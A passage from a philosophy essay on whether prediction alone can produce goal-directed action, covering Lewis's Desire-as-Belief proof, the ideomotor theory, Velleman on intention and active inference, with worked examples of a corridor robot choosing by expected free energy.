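| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that it would be good if Meane got the job is now 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Your credence that it would be good, given that Meane does get the job, is (1/3) / (2/3), which is still 1/2. These two credences differ, so independence has failed.

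Your colleague's statement is true in every case where Meane gets the job, so you learn nothing new about those cases from it. By step 1, the value of Meane's getting the job should therefore stay at 1/2, but Desire as Belief implies that it should rise to 2/3.

The gap can also go the other way. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) consider someone who learns that A and G are not both true. With the numbers above, credence in G falls to 1/3, but credence in G given A falls to 0. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gaps can be large and go in both directions, so it does not help to say that desire is only roughly equal, or proportional, to the belief.

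### Ways out of the argument

Each of the main replies gives up a different assumption. In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), Huw Price gave up the assumption that the relevant belief is unconditional. He matched the desire for A with the credence that A is good given A, so that V(A) = C(G | A). In the example this is 1/2 both before and after your colleague speaks, as step 1 requires, and A and G need not be independent. The change is fairly natural, because someone deciding how much to want Meane appointed should think about the situations in which Meane is appointed.

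Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek offered three replies to the proof in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997). The best known gives up step 1 in favour of causal decision theory, which evaluates A by what would happen if A were true instead of by how likely things are given that A is true. These can differ. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Once value depends on what would happen if A were true, learning A no longer guarantees that the value of A stays the same, and step 2 fails. Williams is not persuaded, and shows that a version of the contradiction returns on some standard ways of defining these causal probabilities. Byrne and Hájek's other replies are that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express what anti-Humeans mean.

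Hájek and Pettit reject the assumption that G stays the same proposition throughout. On some theories, "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this", so what it takes for the sentence to be true depends on the speaker's state of mind. When your credences change, your attitudes may change too, and G with them. The proof then compares your credence in one proposition with your credence in another. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because it gives us no reason to call G the proposition that A is objectively good. A familiar worry is that if John says "this is good" and Mary says "this is not good", they may each be reporting only an attitude, and so not really disagree. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume their minds work alike, they can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, which gives them something to argue about.

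Bradley and List question whether A and G have to become correlated. They treat a possible world as a pair, the ordinary facts and the facts about value, and consider someone whose credences about the two are independent. If she only ever learns ordinary facts, her beliefs about value never change and the contradiction never arises. Your colleague's statement about Meane combines both kinds of fact, so this restriction excludes it. Bradley and List also have an answer for cases where people learn such mixed facts, which happens often. If learning that Meane gets the job is evidence about whether that outcome is good, it is no surprise that learning it changes how much you want the outcome, and step 2 becomes less plausible.

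Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject step 2 in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. Step 2 keeps the values u(w) fixed, but in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using, the value of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. If you are almost sure that you will survive the day, you won't be excited to hear that you will. Once you are certain of something, news of it is neutral, however good it is. So learning A generally changes the value of A.

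They nevertheless think that the simple version of Desire as Belief is false, for a reason unrelated to updating. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You have a credence of 0.99 that saving Ann would be good, and the same credence about Bob. You also want to save both about twice as much as you want to save either one alone. If your desire to save Ann equals your credence that saving her would be good, your desire to save both would have to equal a credence of about 1.98, but a credence can't be higher than 1.

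This case shows that goodness comes in degrees and that beliefs have to track how good something is. John Broome had already proposed this in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), where he argued that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. Saving both friends can then have twice the expected goodness of saving one. Williams notes that Broome's version relies on beliefs about how good complete outcomes are, whereas an anti-Humean may also want an ordinary belief, such as the belief that giving this money to charity is good, to motivate us directly.

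Lewis's proof therefore seems to refute one equation, not the general idea that beliefs about value can move people. It also doesn't quite test that idea. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Desire as Belief concerns how a rational person's desires match her beliefs, and a Humean could accept that they should match but insist that they are separate states and that only the desire moves her. Broome similarly thinks that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept his version.

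### The ranking moves into the beliefs

Suppose the anti-Humeans are right, and the corridor robot has beliefs about value that can move it. It has a credence of 0.9 that finding food would be good and 0.2 that finding no food would be good. If a good outcome counts as 1 and any other as 0, going left has an expected goodness of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 and going right has 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, so the robot goes left.

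If we swap the two credences about value, the robot goes right, just as it did when we swapped the utilities. The beliefs about value play the same role as the utilities did, so the robot still has a ranking, which is now part of what it believes.

The same is true of most of the views above. Nagel's prudent woman believes that she will have a reason to avoid pain, McDowell's kind person sees her friend's need as what matters, and Scanlon's thirsty man takes relief to count in favour of drinking. Without the evaluative part of their view, they would have only beliefs about what is or will be the case, and these philosophers give no reason to think that such beliefs would favour one action over another. Bromwich is the exception, since she thinks that all beliefs motivate, but her example of the fire suggests that something else has to direct the motivation.

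So the anti-Humean view suggests a different way for a system to acquire a ranking, but it does not show that a system without any ranking could pursue a goal. Sinhababu's theory, if it holds for machines, implies that a predictor cannot reason its way to a goal. But if the anti-Humeans are right, a system could in principle conclude from evidence and argument that some outcome is good, and that conclusion could move it. Someone building a model to predict everything would then have to decide whether to include what is good among the things it predicts.

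### Predicting what people call good

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people call things good, cruel or unfair. If a model could predict almost perfectly which actions people will call good, would it thereby believe that those actions are good?

"Returning the wallet is good" can be true when "people will call returning the wallet good" is false, and vice versa. A historian might be able to predict exactly which insults eighteenth-century gentlemen would think they ought to answer with a duel, while thinking that duelling was never good. The philosopher R. M. Hare described a use of "good" in inverted commas, in which a speaker means only that something meets other people's standards. The historian's predictions could all be beliefs about other people's standards in this sense.

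One way to separate the two beliefs is to change people's verdicts without changing what they are judging. Suppose someone secretly pays a panel of raters to call keeping the wallet good. When the model learns about the payment, its forecast of their verdicts should change, but a belief that returning the wallet is good should not, because the bribe doesn't affect whether returning it is good. Training for predictive accuracy rewards a model for predicting the raters' verdicts, even when they are mistaken.

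Such a model might still have beliefs about value. A model that forecasts thermometer readings will probably do better if it represents the temperature and the ways thermometers go wrong. If there are facts about what is good, and people's judgements partly respond to them, a model might similarly predict those judgements by representing how good something is and how people are biased. But it may be able to predict them without representing goodness at all. People call actions bad because they involve injury, lies or broken promises, and a model could represent all of these, and how strongly people react to each, without any further belief about whether such things are bad. We could not tell from predictive accuracy alone which kind of model we had.

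The answer also depends on what "good" means. If "this is good" means "I approve of this", as on the theories that Hájek and Pettit discuss, then a model that predicts John's and Mary's verdicts has beliefs about what John and Mary approve of. To believe that returning the wallet is good, it would have to believe that it approves of returning it, and correct predictions about other people do not amount to that belief, however many it makes. Williams reports Andrew McGonigal's suggestion that someone whose judgements about what is good do not move her has a related but thinner concept of goodness. On that view, a model with no tendency to pursue what it calls good would lack the full concept, however well it used the word. But we would then have to find out whether the model is motivated before we could say whether it has the belief, so the belief could not serve as independent evidence of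 motivation.

Asking the model whether helping is good will not settle the matter either. On Bromwich's account, someone who believes that helping is good would say yes if all else were equal, but she does not claim that everyone who says yes believes it. Her reply to Smith about depressed people relies on the same distinction between saying something and believing it. A language model could say yes without believing it, simply because it has learned what people usually answer.

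In the corridor, a model might assign a 95 per cent probability to people calling it good to find food. That prediction won't send the robot left or right unless something in the robot favours what people call good. An engineer could add a rule that sends the robot wherever it is most likely to find what people call good. It would then go left for the food, just like a robot that believed food was good. But if someone paid people to call it good to go without food, the robot with the added rule would turn round.

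## Action that follows from expectation alone

On the Humean view and most anti-Humean views, action requires both a forecast and something that ranks outcomes. Some psychologists and philosophers think that the idea of doing something is sometimes enough by itself to make a person do it.

James gave the classic account of action that follows from expectation alone in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), calling it ideo-motor action. When the body moves by reflex or accident, the person remembers how the movement looked, felt or sounded. Later, anticipating those effects produces the movement unless something interferes. For example, while talking at the table after dinner, James would find himself eating nuts and raisins. He saw the fruit, had a fleeting notion that he might eat it, and his hand moved without any decision.

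People think of many actions they never perform, and James thought this was because other ideas block them. On a freezing morning, a man may lie in bed for an hour telling himself that he must get up. Then he starts thinking about the day ahead and forgets the warmth and the cold. The idea of getting up occurs to him, and he finds that he is already up. James thought this example contained the data for a whole psychology of the will.

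The man getting out of bed is a good example of acting without deciding, but a weaker one of acting without a ranking. He stayed in bed because he enjoyed the warmth and dreaded the cold, and he thought of getting up because he had duties he didn't want to neglect. His likes and dislikes affected both which ideas came to him and which held him back. Similarly, a guest who disliked raisins would probably have left them in the dish.

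### Testing the ideomotor theory

James relied mostly on introspection, but psychologists have since tested his theory in the laboratory. *The impact of the verbal instruction and task characteristics* describes the modern version with two stages. People first learn what effect a movement has. Anticipating that effect then triggers the movement.

Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel tested this in *Effect anticipation and action control* (2001). Participants pressed a left or right key at random, and one key always produced a high tone and the other a low tone. According to *HiTEC*, one group then had to answer each tone with the key that had produced it, while a second group had to press the opposite key. The first group responded faster. When participants could choose freely, they tended to press the key that had earlier produced the tone they had just heard.

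However, hearing a tone is different from anticipating one. *The Case of Watson vs. James* argues that experiments of this kind do not support James. The tone might simply have become a cue for pressing the key, the kind of stimulus-response link that the behaviourist John Watson used to explain behaviour.

Wilfried Kunde's experiments in *Response-effect compatibility in manual choice reaction tasks* (2001) avoid this problem because the effect comes only after the response, so the effect could not have been a cue. People pressed a key faster if it would turn on a light on the same side as the key than if the light was on the other side. *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, a replication project involving several laboratories, calls such experiments compelling evidence that anticipating an effect helps control the action.

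*A neural network model of causative actions* describes an earlier experiment in which Hommel separated the position of the hand from the position of the effect. People chose which button to press by the pitch of a tone, which came from the left or the right. They are normally slower when the sound comes from the side opposite the responding hand. Each button switched on a light on the opposite side. When Hommel told people to press the buttons, the usual pattern appeared. When he told them to switch on the lights, they were faster if the sound came from the side of the light, so which effect mattered depended on what they were trying to do.

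All these participants had agreed to follow instructions, so they already had some reason to press a key. The experiments support the claim that an anticipated effect helps to select a movement, but they don't show that the anticipated effect would make someone act who had no reason to.

### Habits

A habit may not involve any expectation. A cue triggers a response whether or not the person still values the outcome. For example, someone who has recently moved house may drive to her old address after work even though she does not want to go there.

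Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making an outcome less valuable. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this with rats in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981). The experiment had three stages:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and received another kind for free.
2. With no lever available, the rats ate one kind of pellet and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. They came to reject that kind.
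3. The lever came back but no longer delivered anything.

The last stage has to be run without food, because otherwise a rat could learn from scratch that pressing now leads to something nasty. Rats pressed less if they had come to reject the pellets they used to earn by pressing than if they had come to reject the pellets they used to get for free. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. Adams then reported in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982) that this drop in pressing appeared in rats trained with 100 rewarded presses but not in rats trained with 500, which kept pressing even though they would no longer eat the food.

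It is less clear how easily practice produces such habits in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that, after several days of training, people kept responding for a snack even when they had eaten their fill of it. But in five experiments, Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) failed to produce habits by training people for longer.

A practised rat therefore acts without consulting a ranking of outcomes, although one helped create the habit, since the rat began pressing because it liked the food. Its behaviour is not goal-directed in the sense used here, because the rat keeps pressing when it no longer wants the food.

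### Signals that describe and direct

Some animal signals lead directly to action in a more flexible way. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks run to her. Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the call both describes and directs. It means roughly that there is food here now and that the chicks should come and eat. Millikan named such representations after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

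Millikan explains how a representation can be both directive and descriptive in terms of proper functions. A thing's proper function is roughly what things of its type have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. A representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about what it represents. It is descriptive if its users can do their job in the normal way only when some condition holds. A hen's food call is both. Hens still make the call because it has brought chicks to food, which only works if there is food to find. A honeybee's dance likewise represents both where the nectar is and where to fly.

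Millikan thinks the hen's call leads directly to the chick's running, with the direction set by where the hen is calling from. In her view, the chick does not hold a belief about food and a desire to eat and then infer that it should run. That would take more machinery, because separate beliefs and desires are useless to an animal that can't combine them.

Millikan's chicks come close to the counterexample that an opponent of the Humean view needs. They find food in different places without having to compare eating with going hungry. But if the call works as simply as Millikan assumes, a loudspeaker playing it in an empty corner would attract them just as well, and would keep doing so even if following it never led to food. Changing direction when the call moves helps the chicks only while the call goes with food. Natural selection established that link, as calls that led to meals spread.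 So a system can show some of the flexibility of goal-directed behaviour without ranking outcomes internally, if a process outside it has already sorted the useful responses from the useless ones.

Millikan suspects that human intentions also both describe and direct actions. If a brain already guides a person's actions with a representation of what she is going to do, making a second copy for planning around those actions would be wasteful. An intention to go shopping describes the same thing it directs, whereas the hen's call describes one thing and directs another.

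### Velleman's theory of intention

David Velleman developed the most detailed theory on which an intention is a kind of expectation. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he compares a rational agent to someone looking in a mirror, who is both trying to see their face and presenting it to be seen. Similarly, people try to understand what they do, and they also act in ways they will be able to understand.

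Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, sets out the definition of an intention as an expectation that makes itself true, that the person holds because she wants it to come true, and that represents itself as having both these features. The condition about wanting rules out cases like insomnia. A man who believes that he won't fall asleep may stay awake because of that belief, and may even realise this, but he does not intend to stay awake.

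The mechanism depends on people not acting until they know what they are going to do. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) writes that they hold back in this way because they want to know what they are doing while they do it. Suppose you are in a restaurant and come to expect that you will order the salad. If you order the soup instead, you won't know what you are doing, so your wish to know counts in favour of the salad. You order it, and your expectation turns out to be true. In the opening of *Practical Reflection*, the same wish interrupts an action. You are walking up Fifth Avenue when you suddenly realise that you don't know what you are doing, and you stop until you remember.

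The person wants a description that explains why he is acting, so accuracy alone is not enough. In Velleman's example, his critic Jonathan Dancy is shopping for shoes. "Buying shoes I don't need" might be accurate, but it makes the shopping harder to understand, so Velleman counts it as a reason against buying them. A reason for an action is a consideration that would make the action intelligible to the person, usually because it refers to a motive he already has.

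Velleman's theory relies on desire in two places. An expectation moves a person only because he wants to understand himself. He also needs other motives to begin with, since Velleman holds that reason regulates activity that those motives already drive. If you order a salad because you are hungry, your hunger and your understanding of what you are doing both contribute to the action. Someone who wants to understand himself also has a preference between outcomes, because he would rather make sense of what he does than be puzzled by it.

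In later work Velleman tried to show that this desire need not be specific to action. *Velleman's spandrel* reports his suggestion that the will is a by-product of two more general features, curiosity and self-awareness. A creature that wants to understand its surroundings, and realises that it is part of them, will also want to understand itself. But curiosity is a drive, and being good at predicting is not the same as wanting one's predictions to be right. Whether training could give an AI system a similar drive depends partly on how its forecasts affect the data it learns from, a question that belongs with the dispute over keeping predictors free of goals.

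### Do people want to understand themselves?

Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, admits that his reasons for wanting to believe in this motive are "philosophical rather than empirical". He thinks that even if people turn out not to have it, his arguments will still show that agents of this kind are possible. He then looks for evidence in psychology, starting with a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith.

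Their participants did a very boring task and then told the next person that it was enjoyable. Some were paid $1 for this and others $20. Those paid $1 came to believe that the task had been enjoyable, while those paid $20 still thought it was boring. On the interpretation Velleman favours, $20 seemed enough to explain the lie, but the participants paid $1 could not see why they had lied, so they revised their opinion of the task until what they had said made sense.

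Daryl Bem offered a seemingly simpler explanation, that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would. Someone who praises a task for $1 presumably enjoyed it. Velleman replies that nobody makes this inference without wanting to know the answer, so Bem's explanation needs the same motive. That may be right, but people in this experiment changed their view of themselves to fit what they had done, so it doesn't show that people change what they do to fit what they expect, which Velleman's theory also requires.

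Steven Sherman's *On the self-erasing nature of errors of prediction* (1980) is closer to what Velleman needs. Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity. Many said yes, probably too optimistically. When someone later rang them with a real request, about 31 per cent agreed, compared with about 4 per cent of people who had made no prediction. Making the prediction seems to have changed what they did, but it may have worked through a desire to seem generous or keep their word rather than a desire to understand themselves. *Verdictive Organization of Desire* argues that familiar assumptions about desire are enough to make us expect people's views of themselves to be partly self-fulfilling, so such effects are weak evidence for Velleman's special motive.

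### Objections from Langton and Bratman

Rae Langton doubts that people can form beliefs in the way the theory requires. Holton reports her example of a box containing a card that has whatever colour you believe it has. Any colour would be correct, but you have nothing to go on, so it is hard to see how you could come to believe that the card is red. In *Intention as Faith*, Langton (2004) compares intention with a case from James in which a climber can escape only by a terrible leap. He will make it if he is confident and fall if he doubts himself. The climber seems able to become confident, presumably because he badly wants to live. Velleman could say that ordinary intentions resemble the climber's confidence, since people usually have some motive before they decide. This is a fair reply, but it concedes that knowing a belief would come true is not enough to produce it.

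Langton also asks whether such beliefs are legitimate, since beliefs are supposed to fit the world. Velleman answers that you may predict whatever lunch you like, because "you'll have whatever you say". The *Philosophical Review*'s notice of *Practical Reflection* (1992) objects that such an expectation is not justified, because nothing yet supports it when you form it, and not true, because a belief can be true only by conforming to a reality that does not depend on it. This requirement for truth seems too strict. If a newspaper's prediction that a bank will fail causes a run on the bank, and the bank fails, the prediction was true. The objection about justification is harder to answer. Someone can know that she will have whatever lunch she predicts and still have no evidence that it will be salad rather than soup. The reviewer suggests that "I'll have the salad" is an instruction first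 and only then a prediction, which would mean that the action begins with something like a desire after all.

Langton's other objection is that if you ask someone who has just put butter in her basket whether she was aiming to know what she was doing, she will probably say no. Velleman allows that this aim can guide people without their noticing it, much as the aim of avoiding pain does when they move around. Langton replies that people asked about avoiding pain would probably agree that they were doing so, whereas the shopper denies that she was aiming to know what she was doing. If Velleman is right, she is mistaken about her own motive whenever she acts on an intention. People are often mistaken about their motives, as Festinger and Carlsmith's participants were, so this does not refute the theory, but it is awkward for a theory that says we act in order to understand ourselves.

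Michael Bratman argues against the claim that an intention has to include a belief in success. A man may intend to move a fallen tree from his drive while doubting that he is strong enough. A woman may intend to stop at a bookshop on her way home while knowing that she is forgetful and may well cycle past it. Holton suggests in reply that these people have only partial beliefs, so perhaps they have only partial intentions. This reply fits the cyclist better than the man with the tree, who might be pushing as hard as he can.

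The belief theory does have the advantage of explaining simply why you shouldn't intend to be in both London and Paris at noon tomorrow, since you would then have contradictory beliefs. Bratman (1999), in *Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, nevertheless questions whether reasoning about what to do can be a kind of reasoning about what is true, because the first is meant to change the world and the second to find out how it is. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, but that the intention is not even partly this belief.

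### Several expectations that would all come true

Even if all these objections can be answered, there is another difficulty in deriving goals from expectations. Suppose the corridor robot predicts its own movements and always moves in the direction it has predicted. Its prediction will be accurate whether it predicts left or right, although it is much more likely to find food on the left. The robot therefore can't choose between the two predictions by their accuracy. Holton makes the general point in *Free Will XV* that a person can sometimes affirm any one of several incompatible self-fulfilling propositions and be right. Velleman thinks this helps to explain why the future seems open to us.

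Something else has to settle which prediction the robot makes. Chance could settle it, in which case the robot moves but isn't trying to reach anything. The robot's past behaviour could also settle it. Velleman discusses the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who thought that some intelligent children keep misspelling words because they have come to see themselves as poor spellers. A robot that sees itself as one that goes left would keep going left, wherever the food was.

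Velleman's own theory offers a better way to choose, since some actions make more sense than others given a person's motives. If the robot were hungry, it could understand going left more easily than going right, and if it wanted to avoid food, it could understand going right more easily. The self-fulfilling prediction would help carry out a choice that the robot's other motives already favoured. Active inference is meant to do without separate motives by building the preferred outcome into the predictions, so the robot expects to find food and acts to make this true.

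## Active inference: treating desires as predictions

According to predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience and philosophy, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses. It works to reduce prediction error, the mismatch between those predictions and the actual signals. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains that the brain can do this by revising its prediction to fit the world, which is called perceptual inference, or by changing the world to fit the prediction, which is called active inference. If you expect your bedroom to be warm and it feels cold, you can conclude that the heating is off, or you can turn it on.

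The neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark have argued that predictions can serve as both beliefs and desires. Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, describes desires as webs of prior beliefs, some of which bring about actions, and writes that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Their view contradicts the Humean claim that action needs a desire as well as a belief.

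### How a prediction moves a hand

Clark treats his desire to drink a glass of water as a prediction that he is drinking it now. The prediction is false, so it produces errors, and drinking the water removes them. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes how this is supposed to work in the body. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals it would receive from the muscles and joints if the arm were already up. The prediction triggers reflexes that contract the muscles until the signals match it.

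The brain could also remove the error by changing its prediction to match the lowered arm. Which happens depends on precision, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to the evidence. Suppose the brain predicts that a hand is at a mug, but the senses indicate that it is 30 cm away. If both have the same precision, the best estimate is halfway between them, 15 cm from the mug. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the evidence, the estimate is only 3 cm from the mug. That leaves a mismatch of 27 cm with the senses, which the muscles can remove by moving the hand.

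Yon and colleagues object that precision is zero-sum, because giving a prediction more weight means giving less weight to the evidence that could correct it. While the prediction that the hand is at the mug works as a desire, it can't also keep track of where the hand is. Yet people see their hands moving as they reach, and correct the movement if something knocks the hand off course. Having one part of the brain track the hand while another drives it might explain this, but the brain would then have one state that follows the evidence and another that resists it, which is close to the division between belief and desire that the theory was meant to remove.

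They also point out that people with drug addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. This is less of a problem for Clark, who could say that expecting to enjoy a drug and expecting to take it are different predictions.

### The dark room

If people act only to reduce prediction error, they should be happy to sit in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this "dark room problem" in a 2012 article written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

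Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger doesn't explain why someone would leave a dark room, because hunger there is very predictable. They quote Colin Klein, who wrote in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". A person lying in the room could correctly predict that he would get hungrier until he died.

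Friston answers that surprise depends on what a creature expects. For a model m, the surprise of an observation o is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, −ln p(o | m). If a person's model gives a probability of 0.01 to spending all day in the dark, the surprise is about 4.6. A bat's model might give it 0.9, for a surprise of about 0.1. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) holds that natural selection and experience give creatures such expectations, including an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar. On this view, most people would avoid being shut in a dark room because they would find it very surprising.

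For this to work, the expectations have to persist despite contrary evidence. Someone who has spent a week in the dark room has plenty of evidence that he lives there, but he must still expect not to. Van de Cruys and colleagues call such expectations optimistic. For example, an animal's model may predict adequate glucose throughout a famine, and the resulting prediction errors make the animal look for food. They add that clinical depression seems to be associated with greater realism and less motivation. That fits their theory, but a Humean could equally say that people who want less have less reason to be optimistic.

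In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the room, so that it meets every bodily need. People still wouldn't want to stay. Friston and Clark could reply that people also expect to see their friends and go on hikes. But those are optimistic predictions, and a prediction counts as optimistic only if the person wants it to come true. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation instead of a feast. The theory then uses desires to explain the predictions that were supposed to explain them.

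A defender could avoid this circle by calling the predictions stubborn and leaving out the word "optimistic". However, if theorists can add a stubborn prediction for anything people do, the theory explains too much. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and they give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as either false or empty.

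Pessimistic predictions are even harder to explain. Before a night out, you might predict that you will drink too much and ask your friends to stop you. If predictions are self-fulfilling, this one should make you drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues think that precise predictions about the body's position and movement are especially suited to producing action, and your prediction about the evening may not be one of these. But then the theory needs another prediction, that you won't drink too much, to explain why you ask your friends for help, and a Humean would call that prediction a desire.

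Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, offer a different answer to the dark room problem. Exploring increases prediction error at first but reduces it later, because the explorer learns how the world works. This could explain a good deal of curiosity, but not why a terminally ill patient would take an exciting trip, since she has little time left to benefit from better predictions. Seth and colleagues admit that their approach may not explain roller coasters or poetry in detail, but argue that it produces testable models of simpler behaviour, such as eye movements.

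### Klein's dilemma

Klein posed a dilemma for this view in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). Predictions that drive action must resist revision, yet learning what is valuable requires revising them. Suppose a thirsty woman drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If ordinary evidence could revise this prediction, a long walk without water would count against it, and she might stop expecting to drink instead of looking for water. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she should stop drinking it, which requires revising the prediction.

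One could add exceptions to the prediction, so that the woman drinks when thirsty unless the water is contaminated or she is fasting or on hunger strike. Junker and colleagues think the list of exceptions would have to be almost endless, and Sun and Firestone ask how any exception could get into a prediction that can't change. A Humean can explain the case more easily. When the woman learns about the contamination, she comes to prefer bottled water, and her other beliefs can stay as they were.

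Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that precision can change, so no prediction has to be permanently fixed. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than expectations about the body. When a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths discovers that she isn't, she lowers her expectation, so what worked as a goal becomes more like a belief. Similarly, the thirsty woman might have a very precise prediction that she will stay healthy, which overrides the prediction that she will drink.

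This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma as stated, but it depends on what sets the precision. Van de Cruys and colleagues mainly appeal to confidence that one can reach the expected state, along with innate settings, habits and social learning. Confidence can't explain why the woman leaves the contaminated water alone, because it is just as easy to drink as clean water. She leaves it because her expectation of health has more precision than her expectation of drinking, and giving it more precision here amounts to ranking health above a drink. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) similarly starts from the idea that the brain prioritises certain predictions, but any such theory still has to explain where the priorities come from.

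Junker and colleagues also raise the old puzzle of a donkey halfway between two equally good bales of hay. If its predictions of eating each bale are equally precise, nothing in the theory favours either. They reject the suggestion that random noise in the brain could determine the choice, because the two options would then no longer be equal. The puzzle seems a weaker objection than Klein's, since a donkey that chose at random would still eat.

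### Expected free energy

Since 2015, Friston and others have developed models that plan. The agent considers several actions, predicts what it would observe after each, and compares these predictions with its prior preferences, a probability distribution over observations that it acts to bring about. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) reserves the name "active inference" for this kind of planning, and treats theories that explain movement by precise bodily predictions as closely related. (Control as inference, a family of methods from machine learning, also treats the choice of an action as a problem about probabilities.)

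The agent gives each action a score called its expected free energy, and lower scores are better. If C(o) is the probability that the prior preferences give to observation o, the score of action a is

G(a) = Σ p(o | a) × ln[p(o | a) / C(o)] + Σ p(s | a) × H(o | s).

The first sum, called the risk, runs over the possible observations. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The second sum, the expected ambiguity, runs over the possible states of the world, s. H(o | s) measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state. For example, a camera in thick fog gives an ambiguous picture whether or not there is food in front of it.

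Suppose the corridor robot's camera always shows correctly whether there is food, so the ambiguity is zero. The robot predicts food with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right. If its prior preferences put 0.9 on food and 0.1 on no food, its predictions for going left match them exactly, and left scores 0. The score for going right is

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ −0.301 + 1.664 ≈ 1.36.

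If the preferences instead put 0.2 on food and 0.8 on no food, right matches them exactly and scores 0. Left then scores

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15.

| Action | Score if preferences put 0.9 on food | Score if preferences put 0.2 on food |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 1.15 |
| Go right | 1.36 | 0 |

The robot should go left in the first case and right in the second, although its predictions about what it would find are the same in both. In many models, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−G), so better actions are more likely but not certain. With the first set of preferences, the robot would go left about 80 per cent of the time.

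### Matching and maximising

So far the preferences have worked much like the utilities in the earlier corridor examples. The two differ when the robot has a third option, a hatch that always has food behind it. With the preferred probability of food set at 0.9, the hatch scores ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11. That is worse than the score of 0 for going left, even though going left finds food only nine times in ten.

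No assignment of utilities to getting food and going without it could produce this choice. If getting food has the higher utility, certain food always has a higher expected utility than a gamble between the two. The robot chooses the gamble because it matches a distribution instead of maximising the chance of the distribution's most likely outcome.

To see why, one can split the score into two parts. When there is no ambiguity, the formula becomes

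G(a) = −Σ p(o | a) × ln C(o) − H(o | a),

where H(o | a) is the robot's uncertainty about what it would observe. If ln C(o) is treated as the utility of o, the first part is minus the expected utility. This part is 0.11 for the hatch and 0.33 for left, so the hatch gives the robot more of what it prefers. But the robot already knows what is behind the hatch, whereas going left would settle a question it is unsure about. The formula subtracts 0.33 from the score of left for that information and nothing from the score of the hatch. Seth and colleagues describe this as a reward for expected information gain, and they use it to explain why such an agent would leave a dark room.

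Stronger preferences make the robot behave more sensibly. If C gives food a probability above about 0.96, the hatch scores better than left. But the probability can't be 1, because "no food" would then have a probability of zero. Any action that might lead to no food would have an infinite score, and the robot couldn't use the scores to choose between left and right. The designer therefore has to decide how strong to make the agent's preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) is about this choice.

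*Active Inference* (2026) proposes this framework as a way to study agency in AI systems. It holds that expected free energy includes the classical rule of maximising expected utility and adds an account of exploration. If the robot would learn equally much from every action in the corridor, only expected utility matters and both rules select the same action. Otherwise, the robot may give up some food to gain information.

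### Preferences under another name

Junker and colleagues think that philosophers have confused two theories. Optimistic predictive processing posits only predictions, some of which resist revision, and therefore faces Klein's dilemma. In the newer theory, which they call preference predictive processing, agents select actions by expected free energy. They argue that the newer theory is Humean, although its supporters often say it does without desires.

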